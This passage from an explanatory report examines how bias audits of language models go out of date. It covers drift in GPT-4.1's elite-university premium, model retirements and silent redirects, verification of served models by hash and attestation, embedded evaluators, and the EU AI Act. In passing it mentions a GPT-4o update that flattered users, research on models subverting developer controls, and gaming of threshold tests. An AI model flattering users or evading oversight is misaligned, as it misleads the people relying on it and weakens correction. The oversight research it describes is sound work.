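GPT-4.1 was the only original model still available under its old identifier, `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`. The prompts in both years were identical, character for character. The table gives d for nine effects, with p-values for the change between the two Septembers. Effects of founder origin are measured relative to White American founders, and effects of university country relative to the United States.

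| Effect | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 | Corrected p, calls | Corrected p, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.029 | 0.585 |
| Female | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.357 | 1.000 |
| French | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 | <0.001 | 0.131 |
| Han Chinese | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 | 0.094 | 0.790 |
| Kurdish | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.247 | 1.000 |
| Latinx | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0.294 | 1.000 |
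| Roma | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.357 | 1.000 |
| University in China | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.006 | 0.312 |
| University in Britain | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.049 | 0.609 |

Nine tests are more likely than one to produce a false alarm. The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight, and so on. The disappearance of the French premium had a name-level p-value of 0.015 before correction and 0.131 after. None of the nine changes remained statistically significant at the name level after correction.

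A joint test of all nine changes did find a difference (p = 0.005). The two results are compatible, because several moderate shifts can be unlikely in combination even when each could be due to chance. But the joint test doesn't show which effects changed, and its p-value may be too small. Facchini tested the single effects with a resampling method suited to a small number of clusters, but the joint figure matches the standard formula, which tends to produce too many false positives when there are few clusters.

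The elite premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37, a change too small to detect with only 36 names. The name-level test could reliably detect changes of about 0.18 or more in that premium and 0.26 or more in the origin effects. Almost all of the fall came from the American pair of universities, where Harvard's advantage over Utah shrank from 29,269 to 17,629 euros. The British and Chinese gaps hardly changed. Facchini looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

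GPT-4.1's elite premium was almost the same in the October run, five weeks after the second audit, which is some evidence that the change over the year was real. Two other models were much less steady over those five weeks. The premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a change that remained significant after correction. The premium of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17, a change that did not, and it had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run. One repeat per model is too few to show how much GPT-4.1 normally varies. The study makes it fairly likely that GPT-4.1's biases changed within a year, but it doesn't establish how much any one of them changed.

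### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways in which a provider can make an audit out of date. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but changes how it is delivered, for example with new infrastructure, filters or default settings. Anthropic's hardware and routing faults of 2025 would count as version drift. In product drift, the provider replaces or withdraws the model behind a name, as OpenAI did when it put a new checkpoint behind GPT-4o. The invented lender's new prompt line is neither, because the deployer, not the provider, made that change.

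Answers alone can't show which kind of drift affected GPT-4.1. According to OpenAI's documentation, its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year and can alter the output of an unchanged model. This makes version drift plausible, but the documentation gives no dates. The records from 2025 are also incomplete, because Facchini's software didn't log which model the servers reported using. Billing records support the identification of the other three original models, but the only surviving evidence for GPT-4.1 is the code that sent the requests.

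### The same preference in newer models

Three of the four original models were no longer available by September 2026, so Facchini tested the providers' newer models in their place. In the table, the results for the two OpenAI models come from the same day in September 2026, while the results compared for each of the other providers are a year apart.

| Original and successor | Elite premium (d) | Elite premium (euros) |
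|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 → 0.34 | 12,966 → 24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.42 → 0.41 | 32,141 → 21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 → DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.24 → 0.77 | 31,421 → 75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 → Mistral Large 2512 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 24,084 → 19,691 |

The two measures often disagree. The newer Mistral model gave elite founders a smaller advantage in euros, but its amounts varied much less, so d more than doubled. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium was nearly twice GPT-4.1's in euros but slightly smaller in d. A regulator setting a limit on bias would have to choose which measure to use.

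DeepSeek's change was the clearest. The old model funded 59 per cent of founders, with a gap of 7 percentage points between the funding rates of elite and other founders. Among those it funded, elite founders received about 30,400 euros more than the others. In the new model, the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points, while the gap in amounts fell to 9,400 euros. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have concluded that the bias had fallen by two-thirds. By contrast, an audit of only GPT-4.1's funding decisions would have found no bias, because the model funded every founder in both years.

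All four successors differed from their originals when Facchini tested the nine effects jointly, but only DeepSeek's change in the elite premium remained significant after the strictest correction. For three of the pairs, the comparison can't separate the effect of the new model from the effects of a year of other changes. Some settings also differed. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol and the new DeepSeek model ran with reasoning switched off.

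The direction of the preference was much more stable than its size. The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs on the main pitch, with d between 0.17 and 0.88. Those runs covered ten models, some more than once. In October the premium was positive in 35 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and statistically supported in 33. The other three combinations all involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Female founders also received more than male founders in all 16 runs.

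### Evidence anchoring

From these results Facchini developed a theory of "evidence anchoring", which concerns how long an audit can serve as evidence. This depends partly on whether a bias belongs to a single model or to a whole class of models, perhaps because they learned from similar data. It also depends on whether the organisation accountable for the system, or someone else, controls changes to the model.

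A company that runs a model on its own computers decides when the model changes and can arrange a new audit at the same time, but a company that rents a model can't. If the bias is also shared by the whole class of models, the next model will probably have it too, but the audit covers only the old model and becomes outdated when the provider makes a change. Facchini calls such evidence "misanchored" because the deployer has to account for a model it doesn't control with evidence about a model it may no longer be using.

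The theory is useful for sorting cases, but the experiment was not a demanding test of it. Facchini developed the theory after the first two audits, and describes those audits as a check on whether the data fit it rather than as confirmation. Only the prediction about other pitches came before the data, in an analysis plan of 18 October 2026 that Facchini later amended. The study also deliberately used a preference that was likely to appear in every model, and it was safe to predict that newer models would differ from older ones in at least some effects.

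The French premium was one of GPT-4.1's larger biases in 2025, but it had disappeared a year later. This is a reason not to apply the theory too broadly. An auditor who finds a bias in one model can't assume that the whole class of models has it.

### How much warning providers give

Facchini also examined 43 passages from the documentation, policies and contracts of the five providers and of Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models. One person classified the passages with help from a language model, and no second coder checked them. Readers can easily check the notice periods against the companies' own pages, such as Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy*, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Together AI's *Deprecations*.

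| Company | Notice promised for standard models | What happened to a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months' notice |
| Mistral AI | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months' notice |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: still in service |
| Together AI | 2–3 weeks for removals, 3 days for redirects | DeepSeek-V3.1: removed from the shared service on 14 May 2026 |
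| Google | None | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months' notice |

In two cases, Facchini could compare the notice a provider promised with the notice it gave, and the provider fell short in both. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Its policy allows less than six months' notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. One customer on OpenAI's developer forum described the shutdown as "without required notice". *Mistral Large 2.1*, Mistral AI's page for the model in the study, gives a deprecation date of 27 February 2026, and Facchini found that the company retired the model on 31 May. The six-month policy may be newer than that announcement, since a company can edit its documentation at any time.

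Two cases are too few to show that providers generally break such promises. OpenAI gave exactly six months' notice before retiring GPT-5, and every retirement in Anthropic's published history came with at least 60 days' notice. None of the contracts Facchini read makes a notice period binding, though large customers may negotiate their own terms. The retirement date can also depend on who hosts the model. Microsoft scheduled the same GPT-4.1 snapshot to retire from its cloud service on 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's date.

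Facchini stresses that none of these periods covers the year between the first two audits. That standard is demanding, since a deployer with six months' warning has time to choose a replacement and audit it, even if the first audit was meant to remain valid for twelve. A retired model is at least hard to overlook, because requests to it fail.

Redirects are more troublesome. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after releasing the older model. It had given no warning in earlier changelog entries. In Facchini's runs, the newer model had a higher elite premium (0.61, against 0.41 for the older model) and a higher premium for women (0.47 against 0.25). These are single runs five weeks apart, so the exact differences are uncertain. Customers' software that requested the older model would have kept working. Facchini concludes from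 the documentation that the model's replies wouldn't have revealed the switch, but the October run used the name Gemini 3.8 Flash, so it didn't test this.

Together AI gives three days' notice before redirecting requests to what it calls an upgrade, such as a model with "safety tuning" or a "small data refresh". Either could change how the model treats different groups of people.

### New York's one-year audits

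New York City's Local Law 144 lets an employer use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the previous year (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023, *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*). The audit covers race, ethnicity and sex, and the employer has to publish the results, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023 (Epstein Becker & Green, *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date*).

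The law doesn't apply to venture capital, but Facchini's dates show how an audit can go out of date within the law's one-year limit. Suppose a New York employer had built four hiring tools on the four original models, through the same services, and had them audited on 14 September 2025. The audits would have remained usable until September 2026. But the DeepSeek model became unavailable on its service after eight months, and the Mistral and Google models followed within three weeks. The employer would have had to replace the models in three of the tools, and the old audits wouldn't have described the new models.

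The fourth tool, on GPT-4.1, would have kept working for the whole year. Its effects for women and for several origins matter most here because they are closest to what the law covers. At the end of the year, the premium for women was about the same, but the French premium had disappeared in this sample of names. If an employer had audited a Gemini 3.7 Flash tool on 14 September 2026, the same model name would have referred to a new model 24 days later, with more than 11 months left on the audit.

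A fixed interval is easy to understand, and a regulator can check it by looking at a date. Even so, New York has struggled to enforce it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department had found one possible breach. The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). A rule that depended on changes to each employer's model would be even harder to enforce.

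### What better audits would cost, and who would pay

The first of Facchini's three main proposals is to audit a provider's successive models, or a whole class of models, instead of one. Google's *Gemini 3.8 Flash में नया क्या है*, a Hindi guide to the model, lists introductory prices of $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens. If each call uses 250 tokens of input and 500 of output, mostly reasoning, a run of 5,400 calls costs about $11. Testing six models on six pitches would cost about $400 at that price, though some models cost more. Designing the test, checking the names and paying an independent auditor would probably cost much more than the calls. A regulator or an industry group could pay once and share the results, which would spare small employers the expense.

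An audit like this is good at identifying biases that a deployer should expect, such as the preference for elite universities. It is much less useful for deciding whether a particular tool is fair, because it can't measure the bias in the next model or show how that model behaves with the employer's own prompt. Auditors also need access to older models for comparison. Anthropic says that it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that researchers can then no longer make such comparisons.

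The second proposal is for every response to record the requested model name, the model that answered and a fingerprint of the system. Providers would pay for this, and it should take little engineering. It would have removed the doubt about GPT-4.1's identity in 2025, and it would make a redirect like Google's visible. A model name alone is not enough, because the name returned for Claude Fable 5.1 was the same in September and October while its elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88. The fingerprint would have to change with the weights, serving software and filters, and providers may not want to reveal how often they change those. Customers would also have to trust the record unless they could verify that it matched the running system.

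The third proposal is to repeat an audit whenever the model changes and to require providers to announce changes. This fits the problem best, but deployers would have to pay for a new audit each time a provider updated the model they use. Google released four versions of Gemini Flash between 19 May and 2 September 2026. An employer that adopted each one would have needed four audits in less than four months, compared with one a year under Local Law 144. Large companies could afford this, but small ones might keep using old models for as long as possible or skip the audits.

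Deployers can sometimes pay to keep using the same model. Together AI still lets customers run DeepSeek-V3.1 on machines reserved for them, billed by the minute, and OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Anthropic's listed models generally stay in service for at least a year after release, so an employer that audits one at launch is unlikely to lose it before the audit expires. Keeping old models available places little burden on the provider, apart from taking up capacity it could use for new ones.

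In a cheaper version of the third proposal, the deployer would rerun a small automated test after every announced change and pay for a full independent audit only if the results moved by more than an agreed margin. OpenAI already publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can read, so part of the trigger could be automatic. The test should measure both decisions and amounts, as Facchini recommends, or a shift like DeepSeek's could pass unnoticed. For the origin effects, adding names would help more than adding calls. If the agreed margin is too wide, the changed model could treat some applicants worse without triggering a full audit.

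## Can anyone check that the tested model is the one being served?

Facchini's proposal that every reply should name the model that produced it helps only if the name is accurate. The Silent Updates Scorecard (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) examines whether outsiders can check this from the public record. It found no complete chain of custody, a checkable link from the version someone evaluated to the version customers use, at any of the nine providers studied.

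### What the Scorecard found

Abraham and Bucknall asked 29 questions about each of nine providers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The questions covered subjects such as version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety evaluations. Four further questions applied only to seven companies that host other firms' models. They answered the questions using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access.

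| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names that contain a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Safety test results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to request one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| An evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to link an API response to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |
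| A usage policy tied to a particular model version | 0 of 9 |

Most of these companies clearly test their models. Six publish safety comparisons between successive versions, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 runs to more than 200 pages. But a customer can't verify that the results describe the system answering their requests. Chatbots are even harder to check, because none of the seven providers that run both a chatbot and an API says which dated snapshot the chatbot is using.

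One person scored all the providers. A co-author then checked whether the evidence, more than 270 entries, supported each score, but did not score independently. The totals, which range from 8 points out of 37 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, therefore depend partly on one person's judgement. The zeros in the table are more reliable, because a single counterexample would refute each of them, and the team searched current and archived documents for one. A zero means that outsiders can't verify that a provider is serving the right model, not that it is serving the wrong one.

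### From the GPT-5 system card to the API

Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5, one of the best-documented models in their sample, as an example. An auditor starts with OpenAI's 40-page system card, which reports safety scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. But the API offers dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores, so the auditor can't use it to match them to a model in the API.

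If the auditor guesses that the August snapshot is the right one and sends it a request, the reply will contain a model name, but OpenAI's software fills that in. Nothing in the reply proves that the weights, system prompt and classifiers match those in the evaluation. The auditor also can't tell which edition of OpenAI's usage policy applied to the tested version, because the policy covers the whole service.

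The auditor could repeat the card's tests on the snapshot. A very different score would be a good reason to suspect a mismatch, but a similar score wouldn't prove a match.

OpenAI could repair the first break by adding one line to the card. Anthropic has come closest to doing this. Its Opus 4.7 report says the evaluations used the final released snapshot, and the model has a fixed name in the API. Even so, some of the report's dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions with safeguards removed. Using the highest score is a cautious way to estimate danger, but that score may come from a version no customer can use.

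### One name, ten releases

A provider can change the model behind an alias many times. DeepSeek has offered the alias `deepseek-chat` since May 2024, and over 19 months it pointed to ten successive releases. At that rate, an audit valid for a year would have spanned about six releases. During 2024 the company pointed both `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-coder` to a new model, DeepSeek V2.5, and kept both names so that customers' existing software would still work.

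DeepSeek listed the releases in its public notes, so a customer who logs the time of each request can work out which release probably answered it.

The company hosting a model makes a difference too. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so the same GPT-5 model can answer a question on one service but not the other. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI publishes the numerical precision of its models. Groq automatically moves requests for older Llama models to newer ones. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. An auditor who receives a complaint about a model therefore needs to know who was hosting it, and a test on the developer's own API may not be a fair substitute for a test on that host.

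### Contracts that restrict testing

An outsider who tests versions to compare them may also be in breach of contract. Abraham and Bucknall count six providers whose terms restrict benchmarking. Only Cohere's terms mention it explicitly, by forbidding use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, have broader clauses about competing products, which create legal risk but do not ban benchmarking outright. A provider might stretch such a clause to cover an academic audit, but a university team that builds no product would have a reasonable defence.

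Competitors, at least, do face this risk. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under its competing-product clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking as one of the concerns. Together AI, one of the hosts, forbids "competitive analysis or benchmarking". Read literally, that could rule out repeating the tests that Gao and colleagues ran on its endpoints in 2024, which Together AI passed.

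Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. The proposal seems modest, and it would protect testers who use a model's answers to detect whether it has changed.

### How to prove which files are running

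Proving that the served model is the one in a safety report would start with a manifest, a list of every component that can affect the answers. Each component gets a hash, the short fingerprint already suggested for Grok's prompts. The example below applies this to the invented lender on the day its engineer added a line about employment gaps to the prompt. The hashes are invented and shortened; a SHA-256 hash, a common type, has 64 characters.

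| Component | Who vouches for it | 9 February | 10 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | `7c41…e0` | `7c41…e0` |
| Safety filter | Provider | `b92d…14` | `b92d…14` |
| Serving software | Provider | `03fa…6b` | `03fa…6b` |
| System prompt | Lender | `19af…52` | `d803…b7` |
| Settings and tools | Lender | `55e2…9c` | `55e2…9c` |
| Whole manifest | Both | `a6f0…31` | `4be9…08` |

The last hash, which covers the whole manifest, is computed from the other five, so the engineer's line changes it too. The provider's new checkpoint on 3 March would change the hash of the weights and therefore the manifest hash again. If the lender stored the manifest hash with every decision and kept the old manifests and prompts, it could tell the applicant turned down on 5 March exactly which prompt it had used to assess her and that the weights had changed two days earlier.

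The hosting company Replicate already identifies each version of a model by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash and request the same version a year later. Unless the evaluator can also see what is running on Replicate's machines, they have to trust Replicate to serve the files that match the hash. Abraham and Bucknall therefore slightly overstate what this allows when they say the evaluator can verify that the served files are bit-for-bit identical to the tested ones. A hash is still much better than an alias, because Replicate can't replace the files without either changing the hash or making a false statement.

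A digital signature makes the provider accountable for its part of the manifest. The provider signs that part with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. But a provider could still sign a manifest that doesn't match what it runs, by mistake or on purpose.

Hardware attestation addresses this problem. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's operator can't alter unnoticed. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system in which this environment hashes the weights at startup and signs the result. The attestation also covers the system prompt, the input and the output. The customer checks the signature against certificates from Intel and NVIDIA, then recomputes the hashes of their own question and the answer. Each check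 includes a random number chosen by the customer, so the provider can't reuse an attestation from when the right model was running. The system hashes the weights only once, so the customer also relies on the sealed software to prevent anyone from swapping them later.

The remaining step is to link the running model to its evaluation. *Attestable Audits* (2025) sets out a procedure for this:

1. The sealed environment loads the model, the audit software and the test questions.
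2. It runs the audit and signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model and the audit.
3. When the provider later loads a model to serve customers, the environment compares its hash with the signed statement and stops if they differ.
4. Each customer receives a signed record that connects their prompt and the response to the model and its audit result.

For GPT-5, a record like this would have answered the auditor's question in seconds.

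Cryptography can also provide proof without sealed hardware. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves a particular model generated a particular reply. The provider publishes a commitment, much like a hash of the weights, and then attaches a proof to each answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests using these proofs to catch routing services that substitute cheaper models and attackers who tamper with the output. The mathematics doesn't require the provider to reveal the weights.

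All of these methods prove that the system being served is the one that was tested, but not that it behaves well. A complete chain of custody for the GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have confirmed that OpenAI was serving the checkpoint it had tested, but the checkpoint would still have flattered users. The version of Claude Code with the caching bug had passed review, so its hash would have been on the approved list.

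A changed hash doesn't show how much has changed. Correcting a comma in the prompt and replacing the model both produce a completely different manifest hash. Someone still has to test the new configuration, but they will know that it is new and which component changed.

### Secrecy, cost and urgent fixes

Providers have some reason to keep their prompts, filters and weights secret, but they can publish a hash of a file without publishing the file. A hash can still reveal a component that someone could guess. If a filter's threshold is a number between 0.00 and 1.00 in steps of 0.01, an attacker can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number to each file before hashing it, and revealing that number only to an auditor. The published hashes would still show when files changed, and a company may not want rivals to know how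 often it adjusts its filters.

Stronger proof takes more computing resources. A manifest and a signature need almost none, and a server needs to hash the weights only when it loads them. Attestation needs more. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes running large models entirely inside trusted execution environments as impractical, because memory is limited and processing is slower. *Trusted Model Environment* reduces part of this overhead by using one hardware attestation to certify a key, which then signs many answers with little computation. The memory problem may ease as the chips that run models get their own secure modes, which NVIDIA's certificates suggest is already happening.

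Cryptographic proofs require by far the most computation. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives figures for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. A one-time commitment takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB, and a customer can check it in about 17 seconds. The overhead per chip is about 72× relative to ordinary serving, and about 94× under the heaviest load tested.

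No provider will pay that for every answer, but it could prove a random sample. At 72 times the usual cost, proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7 per cent to the computing bill. If a different model had secretly produced 1 per cent of the answers, an auditor who demanded proofs for 300 chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that the provider couldn't prove. This works only if the provider must keep a record of its answers and can't predict which ones the auditor will choose.

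The most serious objection to a manifest system is that it could delay security fixes. A provider that discovers a new jailbreak getting past its filter should fix the filter at once, without waiting for an auditor. A manifest system allows this, because software can compute and sign the new hash in the time it takes to release the fix. The provider can publish a full description days later, when it no longer helps attackers. OpenAI's hurried prompt change during the GPT-4o episode would have appeared that Sunday night as a new prompt hash with unchanged weights, which would have given outsiders a reason to doubt that the prompt was the original cause.

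### When to announce a change

Rules on AI often require a company to report a "material" or "substantial" change without saying what counts as one. The European Union's guidelines have a threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning. Abraham and Bucknall would replace "material" and "substantial" with three kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
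|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a benchmark, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a set distance | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing allowance or tokenizer | Log the change within a fixed period |

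The component trigger is the most useful of these because it requires no judgement about how large an effect is. It would have applied to both Grok incidents and to the lower effort setting in Claude Code, and a provider could generate the log automatically from its manifests. However, the list of components omits the weights, so a provider could replace a checkpoint without reporting it if the change stayed under the other two thresholds. Adding weights, numerical precision and serving software to the list would fix that, and would also cover changes like the wrong server setting behind some of Anthropic's faults in 2025.

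The other two triggers depend on numbers that Abraham and Bucknall offer only as illustrations. The version used for comparison matters as much as the size of the threshold. If a provider has to report a fall of 3 points from the previous version, ten updates that each lose 1 point will never set off the trigger, although the model has lost 10 points in total. The comparison should therefore be with the last version that had a full evaluation.

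A fixed threshold also gives providers a reason to do well on the test set and neglect everything else. Suppose an update makes a model worse at refusing harmful requests, but random differences between training runs give each candidate checkpoint a 20 per cent chance of staying within the limit on the official prompts. Without cheating, a provider that trains ten candidates and releases the best has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes. The experiments with fishing-trip questions and code templates show how a model can pass standard questions and fail elsewhere.

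Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or giving trusted outsiders a secret set, but accept that neither would completely solve the problem. If the auditor sends secret questions through the provider's API, the provider can log them. Running the audit inside sealed hardware, as *Attestable Audits* proposes, would let auditors reuse their questions with less risk of a leak.

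The GPT-4o update shows how much a trigger depends on the choice of test questions. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, so a capability trigger built from those tests would probably not have gone off. A drift trigger might have gone off, since the change in tone was obvious to users within days. But it would only have required OpenAI to update its documentation.

### Evaluators inside the companies

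Even invited evaluators have had to rely on the provider to tell them which checkpoint they were testing. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol through an API. OpenAI told METR that one of the available versions was the final checkpoint. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post about the results. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. Findings from an early checkpoint may not hold for the one customers get.

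Since autumn 2026, some evaluators have been working inside the companies. Anthropic has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about the company's systems. In November OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on the assessment, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

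NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz both point out that the terms at OpenAI are narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models, starting in early December. OpenAI decides on any request for further access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

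OpenAI and its assessors have not described any plan to compare the tested model with the served one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by six people on whether models try to subvert their developers' controls during training, evaluation and internal use. METR is studying OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce is studying the quality of its alignment tests, and Goodfire is studying the inner workings of its models.

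Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have focused too much on final checkpoints just before release, when some of the worst risks arise earlier, inside the company. That is a good reason to look at training, but it doesn't check whether the public service runs the final checkpoint.

Reports based on inside access also require trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to disclose this and to publish its main conclusions. Relying on METR's judgement is better than relying on the company's alone, but readers can't check that judgement for themselves.

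Embedded evaluators would be well suited to checking that the tested model is the one being served. They would need the checkpoint behind the published safety scores and access to a few production servers of their choosing, picked at random. They could then hash the weights, prompts and filters on each server and compare the hashes with those of the tested versions. An engineer's assurance would not be enough. Apollo's terms, for instance, don't let it publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The result would be a yes or no for each component, so the company would have little reason to redact it. But it would apply only to those servers on that day, so the evaluators would have to repeat the check or install software that alerts them whenever a hash changes.

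## When an update counts as a new system: the EU AI Act

A hash can show that a configuration has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change calls for new tests. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a company has to show that a high-risk AI system meets certain requirements before putting it on the market, and again after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. The duties for these uses start in December 2027, so no regulator has yet had to apply the definition of "substantial modification" to a real update.

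The Act defines a provider as whoever puts a model or a system on the market or into service under their own name. A hiring tool can therefore have two providers: the company that trained the language model and the software vendor that built the tool around it. The employer that uses the tool is the deployer. The invented lender would be both provider and deployer of its loan-screening system, because it built the system for its own use on a rented model.

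### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) of the Act sets two conditions. The first is that the provider did not foresee or plan the change in its original conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. The second is that the change affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

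A change that meets both conditions makes the system legally new, so it needs a new conformity assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), notes that under the EU's general guide to product rules, a company needn't repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect.

The vendor of a hiring tool carries out this assessment itself. Of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. The vendor is therefore also the first to decide whether an update needs a new assessment.

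The definition doesn't refer to the size of a change, so a one-line prompt edit could meet it while a full retraining might not. CERRE's list of changes that could affect compliance includes fine-tuning, revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities, reconfigured filters and new arrangements for human oversight. The paper also discusses changes to a retailer's hiring tool, which the vendor had assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs.

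| Change | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the tool for promotions, and adds staff records and video analysis | Probably, unless the original assessment covered it |
| The retailer uses it for all advertised jobs | Unclear; the purpose is similar but the tool affects more people |
| The retailer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Unclear; this is routine but may shift results between groups |
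| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's settings menu | Unclear; the risk may change although the code and training data don't |
| The vendor installs a newer language model, which significantly affects accuracy | Depends on whether the original assessment anticipated it |

The answer is unclear for three of these five ordinary changes. The Commission planned to publish guidelines on substantial modification during 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a reposted Commission notice. In June CERRE still described them as forthcoming. It recommends that they list changes that do and don't qualify, with numerical thresholds where feasible.

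CERRE also argues that routine updates should generally stay outside the definition, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems. That concern is reasonable, since a vendor that had to repeat its assessment for every fix might delay fixes. But the paper belongs to a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a lenient rule. CERRE also suggests checking periodically whether small updates have together become substantial.

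The definition also fits poorly when one system feeds another. In CERRE's hospital example, one system sorts surgical patients into risk classes, and a second uses those classes to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's vendor retrains it on more recent patients, following a plan the vendor declared in advance. A patient who would have been high-risk before may now be in a lower class, so the ward system waits longer to raise an alarm, even though it hasn't been changed. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification on its own, but the combination has become less safe for that patient.

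### Changes the provider planned in advance

A provider can avoid some later assessments by describing future changes in the first one. According to *Recital 128* (2024), part of the Act's explanatory preamble, changes to a system that keeps learning in use don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the time of the conformity assessment.

Suppose a vendor says it will retrain its hiring tool every quarter on the same kind of data. It also says it will release a new version only if at least 85 per cent of the tool's rankings match those of experienced recruiters and no group's shortlisting rate falls by more than 3 percentage points. A version within those limits would need no new assessment. If retraining cut one group's rate by 5 points, the exemption wouldn't cover that version.

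It is less clear whether a vendor can plan for a new language model in this way. The definition excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned, but the explicit exemption covers systems that keep learning, and nobody can assess a model that doesn't exist yet. A vendor could at least specify the tests that a replacement must pass, much as American regulators let makers of medical devices do. An auditor could not check a replacement against a plan that only mentioned "model updates."

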